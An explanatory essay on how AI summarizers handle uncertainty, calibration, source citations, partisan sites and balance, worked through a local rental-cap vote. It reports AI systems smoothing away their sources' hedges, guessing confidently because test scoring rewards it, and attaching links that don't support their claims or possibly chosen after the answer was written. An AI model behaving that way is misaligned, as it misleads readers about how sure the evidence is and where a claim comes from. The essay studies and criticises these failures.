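Part of the cause may be that the systems open few of the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% and worked mostly from search snippets, typically under 600 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A study's limitations rarely fit into a snippet, and they may not be in the abstract either. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and a few journals.

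Singha Roy and colleagues then tried two remedies: giving the system the full documents and instructing it on calibration. For Sonnet 5, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 61% to 51% with the documents, 44% with the instructions, and 25% with both. For Luna, it fell from 29% to 23% with the documents, 26% with the instructions, and 12% with both. The instructions work better alongside the documents because a system can respect its sources' limits only if it has seen them.

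The wording of the instruction probably matters too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for accuracy and also tells the model to write "the authors suggest" rather than "the study proves" when the source is tentative, and not to change the implied uncertainty of numbers.

Models may also find unqualified claims too convincing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models consistently rated such claims higher than laypeople did. This may be one reason the models write so many.

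*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for medical text, measures how often a summary keeps the source's level of uncertainty ("possible pneumonia" should not become "pneumonia") and how often it adds doubt that the source didn't express. The second measure is needed because a test that counted only lost hedges would give a high score to a summarizer that added "may" to every sentence.

### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

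The simplest way to decide which claims to flag is to ask the model how confident it is. Results from 2026 vary a lot between models.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one part of the test, 123 answers in that band averaged 98.5% confidence, but 83% were right. When almost every answer gets the same high number, nobody can use it to decide which answers to flag. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and somewhat overconfident when the evidence was buried.

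*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Brier scores, where lower is better, ranging from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models generally did better, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Models' confidence estimates can be much less accurate on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometry. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of resolving a conjecture, but it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351 and its expected calibration error was 0.513. Someone who knew the overall success rate and stated 10.3% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.092. Still, the model usually gave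 higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve. The ranking of its estimates was therefore somewhat informative, and flags depend mainly on ranking.

News is very different from research mathematics, and all of these tests covered answers, not sentences in a summary. But developers don't have to rely on the confidence a model expresses in its text. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that the models computed internally for each option were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedging words such as "probably", and finally percentages that the models wrote out. A voter who asks a chatbot "how sure are you?" gets one of the last two signals, while the developer can often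 use the first two.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to how developers train and grade models. A model first learns from a huge body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

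Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it isn't sure, so abstaining never improves its score. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined worked this way. If developers choose and tune models to do well on such tests, they will end up with models that guess.

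Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, each mistake should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), so it does better to abstain.

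Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, base their argument on incentives and did not retrain a model under the new scoring to see how much its behavior changed. But their argument fits NewsGuard's tests, in which unanswered prompts disappeared between 2024 and 2025.

Giving a model web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores higher than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing conclusive. The right answer to the rental question is that the evidence is mixed, but a grader who expects a figure could easily mark that as a failure to answer. Models may also learn to write confident, widely applicable answers because the people who rate answers during training prefer them, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest.

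### How sure the reader ends up

A summarizer with well-calibrated internal confidence could still badly mislead its readers if the text doesn't convey that confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much gets lost in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, 301 people in the United States read a model's answer to a question, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which got between 50% and 63% right on questions chosen so that the models would often be wrong.

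People overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and their confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues call this the calibration gap.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this as the share of randomly chosen pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer got the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. So the systems contained information that could have warned readers, but it was mostly missing from the explanations.

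#### Longer explanations

A second round of experiments varied the length of the explanation. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest were about nine words and gave no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted answers with longer explanations more but became no better at spotting the wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance.

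Most of the questions were on subjects the participants knew little about, and most voters reading about housing research are in the same position. A longer summary padded with plausible detail may therefore make readers more confident without giving them any better reason to be.

#### Matching the words to the confidence

The same experiments varied whether the explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which that wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower. This was a reanalysis rather than a new trial of a system that hedges, but it suggests that simple wording can convey much of the missing information.

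Hedges gave participants a better idea of when to doubt the model, but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough physics or law to replace the model's answer with a better one. A reader in that position benefits from a hedge only by checking the claim or leaving the question open. News readers can usually do either, but the participants were answering multiple-choice questions and had to pick an answer.

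#### Linguistic calibration

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made the reader's confidence a training target. Earlier researchers had called a single statement linguistically calibrated if the confidence of its wording matched its chance of being true. Band and colleagues extended the idea to long texts by measuring the reader's confidence instead. After reading a text, the reader is given a question on the subject and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the answers they are 70% sure of are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

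Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. In the first stage, the original model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and another model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. A claim found in nine paragraphs out of ten might get "90%". Llama 2 7B then learned to imitate these merged paragraphs.

In the second stage, a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to answer a question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. The reward was −0.1 if the reader gave it 90%, −0.7 at 50% and −2.3 at 10%, so a paragraph that made the reader sure of something false was heavily penalized.

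Human readers of the resulting text made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from models trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were right at least as often.

The text is hard to read, though. In a biography of a racing-car designer, nearly every sentence contains a phrase like "I estimate with 75% confidence", and a two-sentence summary has no room for that. The training also needs questions with known answers. Band and colleagues used trivia, but the effect of rentals on rents has no known answer.

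But some questions about the evidence have known answers, such as how many separate studies support the 2% figure, whether the study's range includes zero, and whether the independent review found a clear effect. A developer could show people the rental summary, ask them these questions, and ask how sure they are of their answers. Many would probably be wrongly confident that several studies support the figure.

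### Do readers understand hedges?

Hedges can change how confident readers are in a claim, though readers may each interpret them differently. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants' confidence was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure", with every model and both kinds of question. But these participants were asked to judge confidence, and the hedge came at the start of the explanation. A reader with three minutes might skip a note at the end, so a summary should put the doubt in the claim itself.

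Readers differ in how they interpret hedges. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. Interpretations of other phrases varied less in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), in which five people assigned numbers to the same sentences. Their estimates ranged from 45 to 65 out of 100 for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", and from 85 to 95 for a sentence beginning "I'm positive".

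How sure a hedge sounds also depends on the reader's language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various hedges expressed. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain expressions higher values than most others did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain ones lower values. A summarizer that translates "probably" word for word may change how sure its readers feel.

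Careful word choice solves part of this problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions that people understand similarly enough to use in standard scales for medicine and intelligence work: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". It also notes that a review of 20 earlier studies found agreement, with "possible" as the one clear exception, so a summarizer would do better with the other four. Developers can also match words to numbers by how people usually read them, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does with average readings of 35 common expressions.

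Readers don't have to agree exactly on what a hedge means for it to be useful. Suppose one voter thinks a flagged claim is 45% likely to be true and another thinks it is 65% likely. They would put the chance of an error at 55% and 35%, both above one third, so both should check. Only someone who read the hedge as near-certainty would wrongly skip the check, and they would be no worse off than with no hedge.

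Flags may lead readers to treat unflagged claims as guaranteed. In the earlier example, 3 of the 85 unflagged claims were wrong.

Numbers leave less room for interpretation than words, but the percentages that models write about their own confidence are the least reliable of the signals that Terranova and colleagues compared. Numbers that come from the sources have a better basis. In the rental case, the study itself supplies a range, so the summarizer only has to keep it. The first sentence of the voter's summary was: "Multiple reports show that short-term rentals raise rents by 2%." It could have been:

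"One study found rents 2% higher where short-term rentals were common (likely range: 0% to 4%)."

The new sentence doesn't need "may" or "possibly". A reader who has never heard of a statistical interval can see that the range includes zero. The past tense limits the finding to the places and period studied, and "where short-term rentals were common" avoids claiming that the rentals caused the difference. The range doesn't account for flaws in the study's design, so the voter also needs to hear about the independent review. The new sentence is only six words longer than the original, which takes about two seconds of the voter's three minutes.

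## What should a summary disclose about its sources?

The rewritten sentence gives the voter a range for the 2% finding but omits who did the study and where to read it. AI summarizers usually add links to supply this information, but a linked page may not support the sentence beside it, and a site run by people with a stake in the vote may look like an ordinary local newspaper.

Source transparency means linking each claim to a page that supports it and telling readers briefly who published that page. Summarizers usually provide a link, but the page often doesn't support the claim, and they hardly ever say who published it.

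Xu and colleagues found at least one link, and typically eight, in each of the 7,583 AI Overviews they collected. But in *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,481 AI Overviews for health questions in September 2026 and found that 9.4% had no links. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Their questions were longer than most Google searches, though, and among the shorter ones only 5.8% of AI Overviews lacked links.

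### Precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the two standard measures of how well links support a summary. Citation recall is the share of a summary's sentences that their links fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support the sentence they accompany.

Suppose a longer summary of the rental measure has four sentences and five links:

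| Sentence | Links | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| One study found rents 2% higher where short-term rentals were common. | Two wire reprints that support it; an opinion column that doesn't | Yes |
| A study that landlords paid for found no effect. | One report that supports it | Yes |
| An independent review found mixed results and recommended a smaller cap. | The review, which has mixed results but no recommendation | No |
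| The cap would start in January. | None | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five links support their sentences, so precision is 60%.

The link to the review supports only half of the sentence it's attached to, so it doesn't count. Liu and colleagues count a partially supporting link only when the sentence's links together support everything in it and no single link does so alone. If the summarizer had also linked to a page where the reviewers recommended a smaller cap without repeating their results, both links would have counted.

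Citation recall and citation precision are each easy to game when used alone. A summarizer could get perfect recall by linking every sentence to every page on the web, or 100% precision with only 10% recall by putting one good link in a ten-sentence answer.

Liu and colleagues wanted links even for statements that seem too obvious to need them, and gave "The Pope is Catholic" as an example. What is obvious to one reader may be news to another, and the system may be wrong. (Copilot's mistake about which pope was alive suggests they had a point.)

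Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 and found average citation recall of 51.5% and citation precision of 74.5%. Those products have since changed or disappeared. People tended to rate answers as more helpful when the links were less accurate. The researchers suspected this was because systems that copied closely from web pages had better links but strayed from the question.

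The main problem with the voter's original summary is that its three links lead to reprints of the same wire report. Neither measure would detect this, because all three links could count as supporting the claim about rents.

### How often the linked pages support the claim

Oumi, an AI company, tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the company used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each AI Overview answered correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the linked sources supported each claim.

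Oumi was able to assess 1,609 of the summaries Gemini 3 wrote in early 2026. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. The remaining correct answers, 52% of the total, contained at least one unsupported claim. Of the 4,876 claims in the summaries, 67% had support.

The 39% looks so much worse than the 67% mainly because an AI Overview contained three claims on average, and one unsupported claim was enough to exclude it from the 39%.

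Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but judged support on everything in the summary. So an AI Overview could name the right river, link to a page that confirmed it, and still fail the support test because of an unsupported remark about the river's length. Webb calls unsupported claims hallucinations and reserves the word "trustworthy" for the 39%, but many unsupported claims may be true. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* quotes a New York Times passage that uses the milder word "ungrounded" for accurate answers with incomplete support.

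A reader could have caught some of the errors by opening the link. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a case in which Google, asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, found the website that lists him as a member but stated that there was no record of his induction. In another case, Google found the right tourism page for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but took the wrong river from it.

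#### Reasons for caution

Oumi sells a platform for building AI models like the judge in this study, and Webb's article advertises the platform. The judge also read mainly the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it could have marked a claim as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

Oumi's staff checked the judge by hand on 25 accurate AI Overviews and found very few mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues got a worse result when they compared an older, public version of the model with human coders on 100 statements. The coders marked 67 statements as supported, while the model marked 54. Oumi's newer version may be better, but 25 AI Overviews are too few to tell.

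Answers also seemed to become less well supported as they became more accurate. For 158 questions that Oumi could assess both in late 2025, with Gemini 2, and in early 2026, with Gemini 3, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. Answers that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all 158. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise from 37% to 56% is unlikely to be chance, but with so few questions the true rise could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points.

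Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other.

Errors in the answer key could affect the 91%, but they have no bearing on whether a linked page supports a claim. The complaint about unusual questions is stronger. OpenAI picked questions that at least one AI model had failed, and none of them resembles a dispute over rents. Two other studies used different questions:

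| Study | Questions | Text the judge read | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 | Trending searches | All pages linked from the AI Overview | 89% |
| Webb, early 2026 | Short factual questions | Linked passages | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | Pages linked to that statement | About 57% |

The 89% partly reflects a more lenient test. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any of the AI Overview's links backed it up, even one beside a different sentence. A reader might have to open eight pages to find the right one. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the links attached to each statement, which is closer to what a hurried reader would do. Their 57% includes a correction for the judge's strictness, and the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

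They also found that 20.8% of all statements in the AI Overviews were factual but had no link. Citation recall counts those as failures, and by that measure links supported only about 40% of the factual statements the researchers could assess. The broadcasters' study, which found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers from four chatbots, used yet another standard.

Better sources would not solve this, because a summarizer can misread a good newspaper as easily as a bad one. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the linked sites had little to do with whether those sites supported the claims.

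### Who is behind the page?

A page can fully support a claim and still mislead a reader who doesn't know who published it. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of how chatbots cite partisan sites that resemble local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of 168 election answers from seven chatbots (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one of those 81 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

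In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, though other links sometimes appeared afterward. ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers, and Grok least often, in seven. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the order of the ones in between could easily be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period.

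The analysts used prompts involving 12 sites they had picked, so the 48.2% doesn't measure how often voters come across these sites. The missing warnings are better evidence because, however the sites got into the answers, the chatbots failed to identify them as partisan in 80 of 81 cases.

NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits when people worry about the problem its audit measures. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the audit, but it doesn't make the count wrong. Anyone with the same answers could redo the count.

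Alaska's Senate race shows why a summary should disclose more than a site's name. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, which reported this, is a local outlet with no connection to The Alaska Independent. A voter who saw "according to The Alaska Independent" in an answer wouldn't learn that a political group was behind it.

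Precision and recall can't detect this problem, because a summary that accurately repeats a partisan site's claim and links to it gets a perfect score. Ratings of news sites help somewhat. Xu and colleagues used one set of ratings to show that AI Overviews linked to more credible sites, on average, than the first page of ordinary results. But those ratings covered only about 60% of the links, and raters need time to discover new sites. Someone registered The Alaska Independent's web address on May 30, 2026, and The Juneau Independent's report on partisan sites in the race appeared on August 7. A summarizer working in June might have found nothing about who ran the site, but it could still have described the site as new and its owner as unknown.

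### Do readers want to know?

Disclosure takes up space and may put readers off. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested labels about the use of AI in writing news articles. Their participants could also ask to see an article's source, so the results are also relevant to naming sources.

Researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute. Everyone first read four articles without a label. In two further sessions, some people saw a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." Others saw a paragraph on what the AI tool had done, how editors had reviewed the article and where to report errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see the logo and headline of the original source. The researchers told participants the tokens were limited, although they weren't.

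| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Detailed labels were associated with more source checking and less trust, though trust scores fell significantly only for lifestyle articles. They didn't fall at all for political articles, which are closer to the rental case.

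Some of the increase in checking could also come from people getting used to the tokens, because the session without labels always came first. Four participants said they had used a token to see how the system worked, and eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article. More people said they checked because of interest in the topic (22) than because of trust (19).

These figures cover 34 people and leave out six others who hadn't noticed or read the label in at least one session, even though it was at the top of the article and the researchers had told them to read it. If 15% of paid participants miss a label in these conditions, a voter with three minutes will probably overlook one at the bottom of a screen.

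Even without labels, people asked for the source of nearly a third of the articles, while Pew's panel clicked on a source in an AI Overview in only 1% of visits. Using tokens in a laboratory isn't comparable to everyday searching, but a token revealed only the outlet's name and a headline, with nothing more to read. Quite a few people may want to know who is behind a story without leaving the page.

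Short labels may be less convenient than they seem. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked readers' eyes in an experiment with the same design. People looked longer and moved their eyes more when an article had a one-line label, but not when it had a detailed one. The researchers suggest that a brief label makes readers wonder about something it doesn't explain. A note that "some sources may be partisan" would probably have the same effect, because readers would want to know which ones.

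Twenty-two of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed label. Eleven preferred a one-line label, and eight of those suggested adding a way to open more detail.

Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. If a hotel chain paid for the study behind the 2% figure, the voter should trust the figure a little less after learning that. Prajod and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people trusted news less when it carried an AI label, but the effect was weaker when the label came with a list of sources.

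### Links that nobody opens

Few people click on the sources, but links could still protect those who don't, by letting other people check the summary and giving the summarizer's maker a reason to be careful. Similarly, hardly anyone weighs a bag of flour at home, but most bags contain the advertised amount, partly because inspectors weigh some of them and manufacturers know it.

There is good evidence that links let other people check claims. Xu and colleagues, Oumi, and Agnoli and colleagues all compared claims with the linked pages. NewsGuard could count partisan sites only because the chatbots had cited them, so it would have missed a chatbot that used the same sites without linking to them.

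Outside auditors are more useful than fellow readers for catching errors in AI summaries. When thousands of people read the same newspaper article, one of them may spot an error, and the correction can reach the rest. But chatbots compose a new answer for each user, so a user who catches a mistake may be the only person who saw it. The Decoder notes that even identical searches made seconds apart can produce different AI Overviews.

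There is weaker evidence that source links push companies to make their summaries more accurate. Microsoft's summaries disappeared for the questions that NPR reported to it, which suggests that companies respond to specific embarrassments. The sources cited in Google's AI Overviews seem to have supported the claims less often with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but Oumi hadn't yet published anything, so this doesn't show how Google responds to criticism. Repeating Oumi's test now, with the same questions, would be more informative.

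Companies also have an incentive to display links without making sure they support the answer. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people trust a language model's answers more when they include citations, and unless somebody checks the links, a company can earn that trust even if they are irrelevant.

A link to a page that doesn't support the claim is worse than no link for a reader who won't open it. One AI Overview told a parent to keep their child awake after the child bumped their head, but none of the pages it cited for this advice contained it. The parent could reasonably assume from the links that a medical source had given the advice, but without them might have wondered where it came from.

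A finding by Agnoli and colleagues seems to count against all this. They scored the AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors and found that well-supported ones were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. AI Overviews without links did about as well as the rest. If support is unrelated to accuracy, it is hard to see why readers should care about it.

Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the AI Overviews lost, and a link can't fix an omission. The accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence of whether unsupported statements are more likely to be false. Even if unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones, readers can't use the links to find the false ones.

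One of the researchers' possible explanations, a more troubling one, is that Gemini writes an answer largely from its training and then looks for pages that match it. A matching page would still help a person check the claim, but the claim wouldn't have come from that page, and auditing the links wouldn't reveal what shaped the answer.

### A link or a few words

In the rental case, the voter's summary links to an article about the landlords' study. If 1,000 voters read the summary and click as rarely as Pew's panel did, about ten will open a source, and some will choose a wire reprint. So perhaps three or four will learn from the link that landlords paid for the second study. Everyone who reads the sentence about that study would learn this if it included the words "that landlords paid for".

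Clicking the link might not help a reader judge the partisan article. Suppose the article says the cap would eliminate 400 jobs, and the summary repeats this with a link. The link is accurate because the page does make that claim, but a voter who opens it will see what appears to be a local newspaper and would have to search again to find out who runs it. The summary could instead read: "According to a site run by opponents of the cap, it would eliminate 400 jobs." This adds nine words, and most readers would know at once how much weight to give the claim.

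A summary should still include a link when it describes who is behind a source, because that description is one more claim the summarizer can get wrong. A chatbot that calls an independent newspaper partisan misleads the reader and wrongs the newspaper. The description needs its own support, such as a page on who owns the site. Many readers will see only the description because they won't click, but an auditor or a suspicious voter can use the link to check it.

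A summary can also mislead by naming the interests of only one side, as the original summary did with the word "landlords". If the ten articles don't mention who paid for the first study, the summary can note the omission in a short clause.

A source's interest in a finding doesn't prove the finding wrong. Oumi's business is a reason to look at how Agnoli and colleagues tested Oumi's judge, but not to ignore Oumi's study. Similarly, a voter who learns that landlords paid for a study has a reason to want the independent review.

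One link to the study itself would be better than three to reprints of the same wire report, since a study usually lists its funders and limitations. The other links could then go to the landlords' study and the review.

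## What does balance require on a contested issue?

A summary can link every claim to a supporting page, name each page's publisher, and still present only one side of a dispute.

### How far a slanted summary moves opinion

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote these summaries from the 12 results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

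The summaries therefore added no information that wasn't already on the page. People's opinions still moved toward whichever side the summary took, as the researchers had predicted. The table shows the size of each shift compared with people who saw the same results without a summary. Shifts are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
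|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to consume it | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

People who saw a summary of a product's benefits rated it about three-quarters of a point higher on a six-point scale than people who saw a summary of its harms, although both groups saw the same search results.

The policy question was about restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, and only the summaries of harms clearly affected the answers. But the difference between the two columns could be due to chance in every row, so the results don't show that warnings persuade better than praise.

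Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on opinions of the product but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic, and people with more trust in AI were easier to sway on several measures. The researchers asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, so the page may have affected those answers. A voter who has never read housing research is probably easier to sway than most.

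Participants in the experiment did not choose the topic and could not click on the results, whose web addresses were invented. The lack of clicking is a smaller limitation, since Pew's panel hardly ever clicked on the sources in an AI Overview. A bigger one is that participants gave their opinions within minutes, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The summaries were also one-sided on purpose, so the experiment measures the effect a slanted summary can have, but not how slanted real summaries are.

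Effects of this size could still decide a close vote. Suppose voters are evenly split on a measure, opinions follow a bell curve, and a slanted summary shifts its readers by 0.23 standard deviations. About 9 in every 100 readers would change sides. If a fifth of voters read the summary, the "yes" vote would move by nearly two points, provided the effect lasted until election day.

### Settled facts, open questions and values

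The rental measure raises at least three questions. The first is when the cap would start, which anyone can look up in the measure. The second is whether short-term rentals raise rents, which researchers haven't settled. The third is whether slightly lower rents would justify restricting what people do with their homes, which no study could answer.

Fairness requires different things for different kinds of questions. On a settled question, a summary should give the answer. It can mention that some people reject the answer, without treating it as doubtful. On an open factual question, the summary should describe the evidence on each side in proportion to its strength, which may have little to do with how many people hold a view or how loudly they argue for it. When the disagreement is about values, the summary should describe each position in words its supporters would accept and leave the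 verdict to the reader.

Most topics mix settled facts, open empirical questions and questions of values. It is settled that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria. Whether drinking it in childhood protects against asthma is still open, and whether adults should be free to buy it is partly a question of values. A summary that covers only the benefits gives an unfair account of the asthma question and endangers readers by leaving out the bacteria.

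Developers describe in general terms which issues call for balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks for multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Neither phrase provides a way to recognize such cases.

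Philosophers of education have argued for decades about what teachers should present as controversial. One option is to treat a question as open if enough people disagree about it. Michael Hand (2008), in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, defends a test that goes back to Robert Dearden, under which a question is open only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Evolution is still an open question in the United States by the first test, but not by the second.

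Hand's test seems better for factual questions, because if a summarizer went by how many people hold each view, a big enough advertising campaign could make it treat any fact as doubtful. The drawback is that somebody has to judge what the evidence allows. A teacher who gets this wrong misleads one class, but a widely used AI system may spread the same mistake to millions of readers.

### False balance and its opposite

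False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence clearly favors one. The classic study is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35% covered both views but emphasized the human contribution, in line with what most climate scientists had concluded.

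The reporters were mostly following a professional rule to quote both sides. Maxwell Boykoff later found that the pattern had largely disappeared from US newspapers by 2006, so journalists can unlearn it.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. He also showed some of them a comment from one economist on each side. People who read the comments saw less difference between statements that nearly all the economists agreed on and statements that divided them, even though they had the exact numbers.

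A two-sentence summary of a dispute naturally gives each side one clause, which can make the sides look evenly matched. Koehler's result suggests that adding "but most experts agree with the first" might not fully correct that impression. On a lopsided question, it may be better to say only that a minority disagrees, without giving its argument.

The opposite fault is to declare an open question settled. In February 2020 The Washington Post reported that a US senator was repeating a "debunked" theory about the coronavirus and a laboratory in Wuhan. It removed the word in a 2021 correction because nobody had established where the virus came from.

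AI summarizers seem more prone to this second fault, judging by how often Singha Roy and colleagues found research agents understating the uncertainty in their sources. A rule against false balance could make this worse if developers enforced it by rewarding confident verdicts.

### Five articles, one study

A summarizer that counts articles will find five for higher rents and two against, but one that counts studies will find one on each side, plus the mixed review.

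Goldman's point about sources that merely repeat each other can be put in numbers. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the voter starts with even odds that short-term rentals noticeably raise rents. Suppose also that a decent study finds an effect 75% of the time if there is one and 25% of the time if there isn't. The first study's finding of an effect has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. A newspaper that reprints the report would have done so whether or not the finding was right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the landlords' study is equally good, its finding of no effect has a ratio of one third, and the odds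 return to even.

| What the voter counts | Calculation | Chance that rentals raise rents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven articles, five against two | 3⁵ × (1/3)² = 27 | 96% |
| Two studies of equal quality | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 50% |
| Two studies, with less weight on the landlords' | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 67% |

Counting articles makes the voter almost certain about a question the evidence leaves open. Giving less weight to the landlords' study because of who paid for it makes a much smaller difference.

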